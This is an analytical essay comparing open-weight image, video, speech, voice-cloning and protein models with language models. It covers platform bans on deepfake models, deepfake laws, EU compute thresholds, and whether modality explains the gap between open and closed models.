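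On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people. According to its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), specialist payment companies required this before they would continue negotiations, and Civitai had to finish within the week. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, even in innocent pictures, which closed a gap in the earlier rules. Civitai also cited new laws in America and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*), but the payment companies set the deadline.

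The ban had a large effect on the number of models available. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. Many others moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site (404 Media, 2025). In July payment companies pressured Tensor.Art too, and it "temporarily" restricted pornography and celebrity models (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

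These are counts of files, and the number of abusive pictures may have fallen by much less. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it or share it privately. The ban also did not affect tools that need only one photo of the victim. Still, someone who used to find a ready-made model in one search now had to look elsewhere or make one, and casual users are the most likely to give up. Of the limits applied after release, the ban has the clearest measured effect.

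Pressure from payment companies also led to the removal of legal fetish art and harmless portraits, and the companies do not have to explain their decisions to the public. This pressure works best on a well-known business with many card customers. Undressing services that take cryptocurrency are harder to reach, and a site that earns little from this kind of content has less to lose. Hugging Face is probably such a site, especially since Nvidia bought it.

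### Who has to obey the new laws

Most laws against sexual deepfakes apply to people who share the pictures or to websites that display them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such a picture of an identifiable person without consent, and platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. According to CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), 48 states also have their own laws. These laws work equally well against pictures from open and closed models because they don't depend on which model made the picture. But they can be used only after somebody has published the picture and the victim has found it.

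Prosecutors can also seize whole websites. In September 2026, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 sites with fake sexual pictures of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). The operation took down a lot of material at once but did not affect the models that made the pictures.

British law also applies before an image is shared. Hawkins and colleagues noted that the Online Safety Act had been criticised for banning the sharing of deepfakes but not their creation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addressed this for England and Wales by making it an offence to create, or request, a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government put to Parliament in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with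 up to five years in prison.

An offence of possession is unusual because it applies to weights on a private computer, which hosting rules can't reach. It doesn't cover general-purpose image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which nobody designed to make CSAM. Police still have to find the weights, presumably most often while searching a suspect's computer for other reasons. The law can punish offenders and deter some other people, but it can't stop the model from working.

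The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content. After the AI Forensics investigation, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In the US Congress, a letter on the Joint Economic Committee's site (2026) questioned what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children. The referral and the letter are demands for action, not penalties.

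In July 2026, the EU was also moving towards a ban on undressing apps (Moon, 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*). A ban on a service can work even when the service runs on open weights, because authorities can fine the operator or block the site. It would be much less effective against an operator who hides abroad or a person who runs the same model at home.

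The EU's AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic pictures so that software can recognise them. This may help platforms label the output of large commercial services. But someone who makes fake nudes with an open model can usually skip the marking step or remove the mark, and a labelled picture can still humiliate its victim.

### Whether compute thresholds reach image generators

The AI Act also sets rules for general-purpose models, based partly on how much computation was used to train them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into pictures or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are open.

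Image generators can reach the lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP, but none has reached the higher one of $10^{25}$, as far as their published figures show. The first Stable Diffusion took about half of the lower threshold, so it would not normally count as general-purpose. Z-Image took about three times the lower threshold and would need more than 30 times as much computation to reach the higher one. A developer whose model falls between the two mainly has to document it, respect copyright and summarise its training data, and can skip much of the documentation if the model is open enough. None of these duties would stop the model from producing fake nude images of real people.

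The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this isn't automatic. The rules are even less likely to cover people who adapt models, because under the guidelines someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original computation. For Z-Image that is roughly 105,000 GPU-hours, or twelve years on a single chip, whereas training an adapter of a real person takes a small fraction of a day.

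The higher threshold also misses some strong language models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took only about a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Training compute has some connection with the ability to find software flaws, but almost none with the harm from fake nudes, which people were already making with the low-compute models of 2022.

Rules can instead be based on what a model can do. In October 2026, according to InternetUA, China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that automatically find software flaws. Many of the strongest open language models come from Chinese companies, so such controls could matter more than any compute threshold if the authorities treat publishing weights as an export.

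## Testing whether modality explains the difference

A model's modality is the kind of content it produces, such as text, images or video. Gil expected open image generators and open language models to diverge because of their modality, but the two models that started the argument also differed in many other ways.

| | Stable Diffusion | LLaMA (largest version) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.86 billion in the denoising network | 65 billion |
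| In public hands since | August 2022 | March 2023 |
| Who paid | Stability AI, a start-up | Meta, an advertising company |
| How people got it | A release that allowed commercial use | A leak of a research-only model |
| Market | Design and illustration | Search, office work, programming |
| Main harm feared | Sexual pictures of real people | Scams and hacking |

Any of these differences could explain why one model did better than the other by some measure. Written as a sum,

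$$\text{difference in outcome} = \text{effect of modality} + \text{effect of size} + \text{effect of sponsor} + \dots$$

which is one equation with at least six unknowns. Statisticians call the other factors confounders, because they vary along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result. More cases help only if they break the pattern, for instance a large image generator or a small language model.

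### Crossing size with modality

Both of those exist, so size can be varied separately from modality. The memory figures are for the weights alone, at 4 bits each.

| Model | Modality and size | Weights | Memory | Who can run and adapt it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Small, images | 5.6 billion | 2.8 GB | Someone with a gaming card | Black Forest Labs, a start-up |
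| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Large, images | 80 billion | 40 GB | Someone with a workstation or server | Tencent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Small, text | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Someone with a good gaming card | Alibaba |
| Kimi K3 | Large, text | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A firm with a large server | Moonshot, a heavily funded start-up |

Size correctly predicts which of the four models people can run at home. The rule that people can run image models at home but not language models holds for only two of them, Klein and Kimi K3. Size is also a better predictor than modality of which models people can adapt, since people can mostly adapt only what they can run. Black Forest Labs had LoRA tools ready for Klein on the day of its release.

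Model size is a weaker predictor of who can pay to develop a model. Start-ups made both the smallest and the largest of these models, though Moonshot needed far more money than Black Forest Labs did.

The comparison is also uneven because the "large" image generator has one thirty-fifth as many weights as the large language model. Nobody has published an image generator with a trillion weights, perhaps because extra size seems to improve quality little. In Arena votes from February 2026, collected by OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 1,151 and FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion weights, scored 1,150. By September, the best open image generator had only 7 billion weights. Tencent also cut HunyuanImage 3.0 to 20 billion weights, small enough for a single RTX 4090, and reported that quality stayed competitive. Cutting Kimi K3 by the same proportion would leave 700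 billion weights.

If image generators can be small because they only have to make images, then modality is the underlying cause of the difference and acts through size, so size isn't purely a confounder. People who use a small model give up less quality with images than with text, which supports this explanation.

### Image generators built on language models

The comparison also depends on text and images coming from different models, which is no longer generally true. As early as 2023, *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* described CM3Leon, an image generator that worked like a language model. It had 7 billion weights and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took about $10^{23}$ FLOP by the usual formula, twice as much as Stable Diffusion. It took 9 to 12 seconds to generate a 256-by-256-pixel image.

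OpenAI brought the approach to a mass audience in March 2025. DALL-E was a diffusion model that ChatGPT called as a separate tool. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), its replacement is autoregressive, meaning it generates a picture piece by piece, and is built into GPT-4o, where it can use everything the language model has learned. OpenAI has not published the details. The newsletter Interconnects reported the best guess at the time, that GPT-4o drafts the picture token by token and a diffusion model then finishes it.

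Google has also built an image generator on a language model. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives no separate architecture or training data for the image model and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the underlying language model.

Tencent released the weights of a model that generates both text and pictures. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the company started from its language model Hunyuan-A13B, which uses 13 billion of its 80 billion weights per token, and trained it further on pictures and text together. The model still writes text token by token but makes pictures by diffusion, and each patch of a picture can use information from every other patch because a picture has no natural reading order. Tencent also found that the network's experts increasingly specialised in either text or pictures in the deeper layers.

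Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, from November 2026, goes further and does not use diffusion. Its tokenizer divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each with one of 196,560 codes (*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, 2026). The model predicts the codes in sequence, as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 codes, about as many tokens as a 3,000-word essay. Nvidia began with its language model Nemotron 3 Nano and retrained it on about 374 million pictures with captions, 48 million of which it had generated with Z-Image.

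Some language models now use diffusion, a method borrowed from image generators. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs Diffusion Image* describes an image generator that the company built by adding picture codes to the vocabulary of one such model. The method of generation therefore no longer separates image generators from language models.

### One network, two modalities

Comparing Nemotron 3 Nano with Nemotron-Labs-Image comes close to a controlled experiment. The two models share a sponsor and a basic design, and each has about 30 billion weights, of which it uses 3 billion per token. The main technical difference is that one generates text and the other generates images.

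The image model is harder to run than the text model. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B*, a model database entry, lists the text model at about 17 GB in 4-bit form, which fits on one RTX 4090. Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that the image model is a 133 GB download, that Nvidia's reference setup uses four H100 chips, and that the licence permits only non-commercial research and evaluation. Businesses, by contrast, may use the text model.

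Modality probably explains little of the difference. The image model's 133 GB file uses about four bytes per weight, so Nvidia apparently published it without compression. At 4 bits per weight it would take about 17 GB, like its parent. The licence was also Nvidia's choice, and in the same week Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released an image model that businesses may use freely.

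### Whether images are still a separate, cheap problem

Tencent hasn't published a bill for HunyuanImage 3.0, but its size allows a rough estimate. Tencent reported training the underlying language model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes

$$6 \times 13 \times 10^{9} \times 20 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The team then had nearly 5 billion pictures. At the smallest training size each takes up 256 positions, so one pass over all of them takes

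$$6 \times 13 \times 10^{9} \times 256 \times 5 \times 10^{9} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about a sixteenth as much. Training on larger pictures adds to that, but learning to read may well have cost more than learning to draw, as it did for Z-Image. If other developers build on published language models, open image generation depends on companies continuing to publish them.

Language ability also improves pictures after the generator has been trained. In the full Nvidia system, language models plan the picture, look things up if necessary, have the generator make up to four versions, and pick the best. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* tested the same generator alone and with two sets of language models directing it. The scores measure whether a picture contains what the user asked for.

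| Setup | GenEval | GenEval2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Labs-Image alone | 80.97 | 31.71 |
| With Nvidia's language models | 86.40 | 52.56 |
| With OpenAI's GPT-6 | 92.86 | 65.43 |
| GPT Image 2, for comparison | 89.00 | 81.00 |

The score on the harder test doubled without any change to the generator's weights. News reports that Nvidia's model had beaten GPT Image 2 relied on the score with GPT-6, so the winning system included a closed OpenAI model. The generator alone scored below several open rivals with 8 billion weights or fewer. GPT-6 also helped more than Nvidia's own language models did, which suggests that a company with better language models can use them to produce better images.

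The merger also affects safeguards. OpenAI reported that on requests from outside testers, filters alone kept 95.5% of results within its rules, and letting the chat model refuse requests first raised that to 97.1%. Adding these refusals also lowered the share of legitimate requests the system accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%. Users of an open model could remove such refusals.

Gil's premise still describes part of the field. Klein and Qwen-Image-2.1 are small generators that compete with much larger ones, and a start-up can afford to train them. They are good at making attractive pictures, but making an accurate infographic requires understanding the subject, which is a language problem.

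### Video

Video is a useful test because people use it much as they use images, but its costs resemble those of large language models. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a high-resolution clip easily reaches a million tokens, about 250 times as many as a large picture. Computation in attention layers grows with the square of the token count, so the clip requires about 60,000 times as much. Efficient designs avoid some of this computation, and Open-Sora 2.0, a respectable open video model, cost about $200,000 to train in 2025. The leading developers don't publish their training costs.

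In February 2026 open video models were far behind closed ones. On Arena, Google's Veo 3.1 had 1,392 points and Kandinsky 5.0 Pro, the best open model, had 1,178, which means Veo would win 77% of votes between the two. The best closed image model would win 64% against the best open one. Much of the video gap came from sound, which Kandinsky lacks. The older Veo 3 had 1,340 points with sound and 1,256 without, and the silent version would win only 61% of votes against Kandinsky. In May, the top twelve video models on Arena were all closed (Arena, 2026).

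By November, a ranking based on Artificial Analysis' votes had at least one open model in the top three for quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). The model was presumably MiniMax H3, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in July. The two rankings use different voters and prompts, so the change from the earlier ranking may be smaller than it looks.

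The lead among open video models depended on that one release. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 has 1,159 points, and Pika H3 Flex, apparently an adaptation of it, has 1,124. The next open model, from Lightricks, has 939. If MiniMax had kept H3 closed and nobody had adapted it, the top open score would be 220 points lower, a larger difference than the one between Veo and Kandinsky in February.

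Sand.ai, a Chinese start-up, launched MAGI-2, a video model with 480 billion weights, in late November and said it planned to publish the weights soon. MAGI-2 ranked first for turning a picture into a video on Artificial Analysis, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). A 30-second clip costs 15 yuan (about $2), which the report puts at a tenth of the price of comparable closed models. If Sand.ai publishes the weights, they will take up 240 GB even at 4 bits each, so home users would be no better able to run MAGI-2 than a large language model, although its modality is close to that of Stable Diffusion.

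### Speech, voices and proteins

Three further modalities show how differently small models can turn out.

| Modality | Open model | Quality gap | Cost of the final training run | Main misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | MiniMax H3 | Small in November 2026 | $200,000 for a 2025 model; unknown for the leaders | Sexual deepfakes |
| Speech recognition | Whisper | Small in 2025 | About $10,000 | Mass transcription of private calls |
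| Voice cloning | Chatterbox | Small in 2025, on its developer's test | Probably thousands of dollars | Impersonation and fraud |
| Protein structure | Boltz-1 | About six months in 2024 | About $34,000 for AlphaFold 2 | Help with designing toxins |

Speech recognition turns a recording into text. OpenAI published the weights of its recogniser Whisper in September 2022, while it was keeping DALL-E 2 closed. The main part of Whisper has about 0.64 billion weights, and training covered roughly 270 million half-minute clips of 1,500 positions each:

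$$6 \times 0.64 \times 10^{9} \times 1500 \times 270 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 5,000 hours on an A100. Whisper produces text, yet it runs on a laptop and any business may use it. OpenAI later sold more accurate closed speech recognisers, but in 2025 open models from Nvidia were at or near the top of the main public ranking. A state or company could use such a model to search millions of recorded calls, which is a serious danger even though the victims would probably never learn of it.

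Voice cloning imitates a particular person from a short recording. Chatterbox, a voice-cloning model that Resemble AI released in 2025, has about half a billion weights and uses a small version of Llama's design. Resemble AI reported that listeners preferred it to ElevenLabs, a leading closed service, but a developer's own test is weak evidence. The best-known political abuse of voice cloning used a closed system. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote, and researchers traced the voice to ElevenLabs. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorised voice generation among the risks the company evaluated, because a general model that can speak may also be able to imitate people.

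Protein models predict the shape of a molecule from its sequence of building blocks. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021. Training it took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which would have cost roughly $34,000 to rent. In May 2024, DeepMind initially made AlphaFold 3 available only through a website. By November, a team at MIT had released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. Designing a toxin takes more than predicting a shape, and anyone who designed one would still have to make it in a laboratory.

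Some protein models take a lot of compute to train, though. The largest version of ESM3, a 2024 model that can also design proteins, took about $10^{24}$ FLOP, a third as much as DeepSeek-V3. ESM3's developer kept that version closed and published one with 1.4 billion weights, after removing data on viruses and toxins from the smaller model's training set.

### Where modality does and doesn't matter

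Modality has its clearest effect on harm. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has fewer than a billion weights and can make fake nudes, which do direct harm. No language model of that size could run a serious cyberattack. Size cannot explain this difference, because the models compared are the same size. But modality doesn't fully predict which outputs do direct harm, since written threats also do direct harm and a cloned voice usually has to deceive somebody first.

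Tolerance of error supplies another argument, and it is stronger than Gil's comparison of pixels with words. A person can look at four pictures in a few seconds and keep the best. If half of a model's pictures are good enough, at least one of four will be

$$1 - 0.5^{4} \approx 94\%$$

of the time. A worse model with a 45% success rate still manages 91%. Now take a language model doing a job of 50 steps that must all succeed. With 99% reliability per step it finishes 61% of the time, and with 98% only 36%:

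$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

These numbers are invented, but they fit the small gap between open and closed models in chat and the wide one in agent work. Chat and agent work are both text, which limits the argument. The gap depends on how long the job is and how easily someone can check the result. A joke is as easy to judge as a picture. Four attempts at a 30-second video cost $8 on MAGI-2 and take two minutes to watch, so choosing the best video is less convenient.

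Open image generators had the shorter lag in 2022, but by late 2026 open language models did on most published measures. This reversal is evidence against modality as the cause of the lag, because the modalities stayed the same. Modality could still matter if its effect changed over time, for instance once good pictures began to require a good language model, but a changing effect can't support a fixed rule that openness suits images. Individual companies' decisions explain several of the changes more directly. MiniMax published its best video model and Alibaba held back its best image generator, and each decision moved the gap by more than 50 points.
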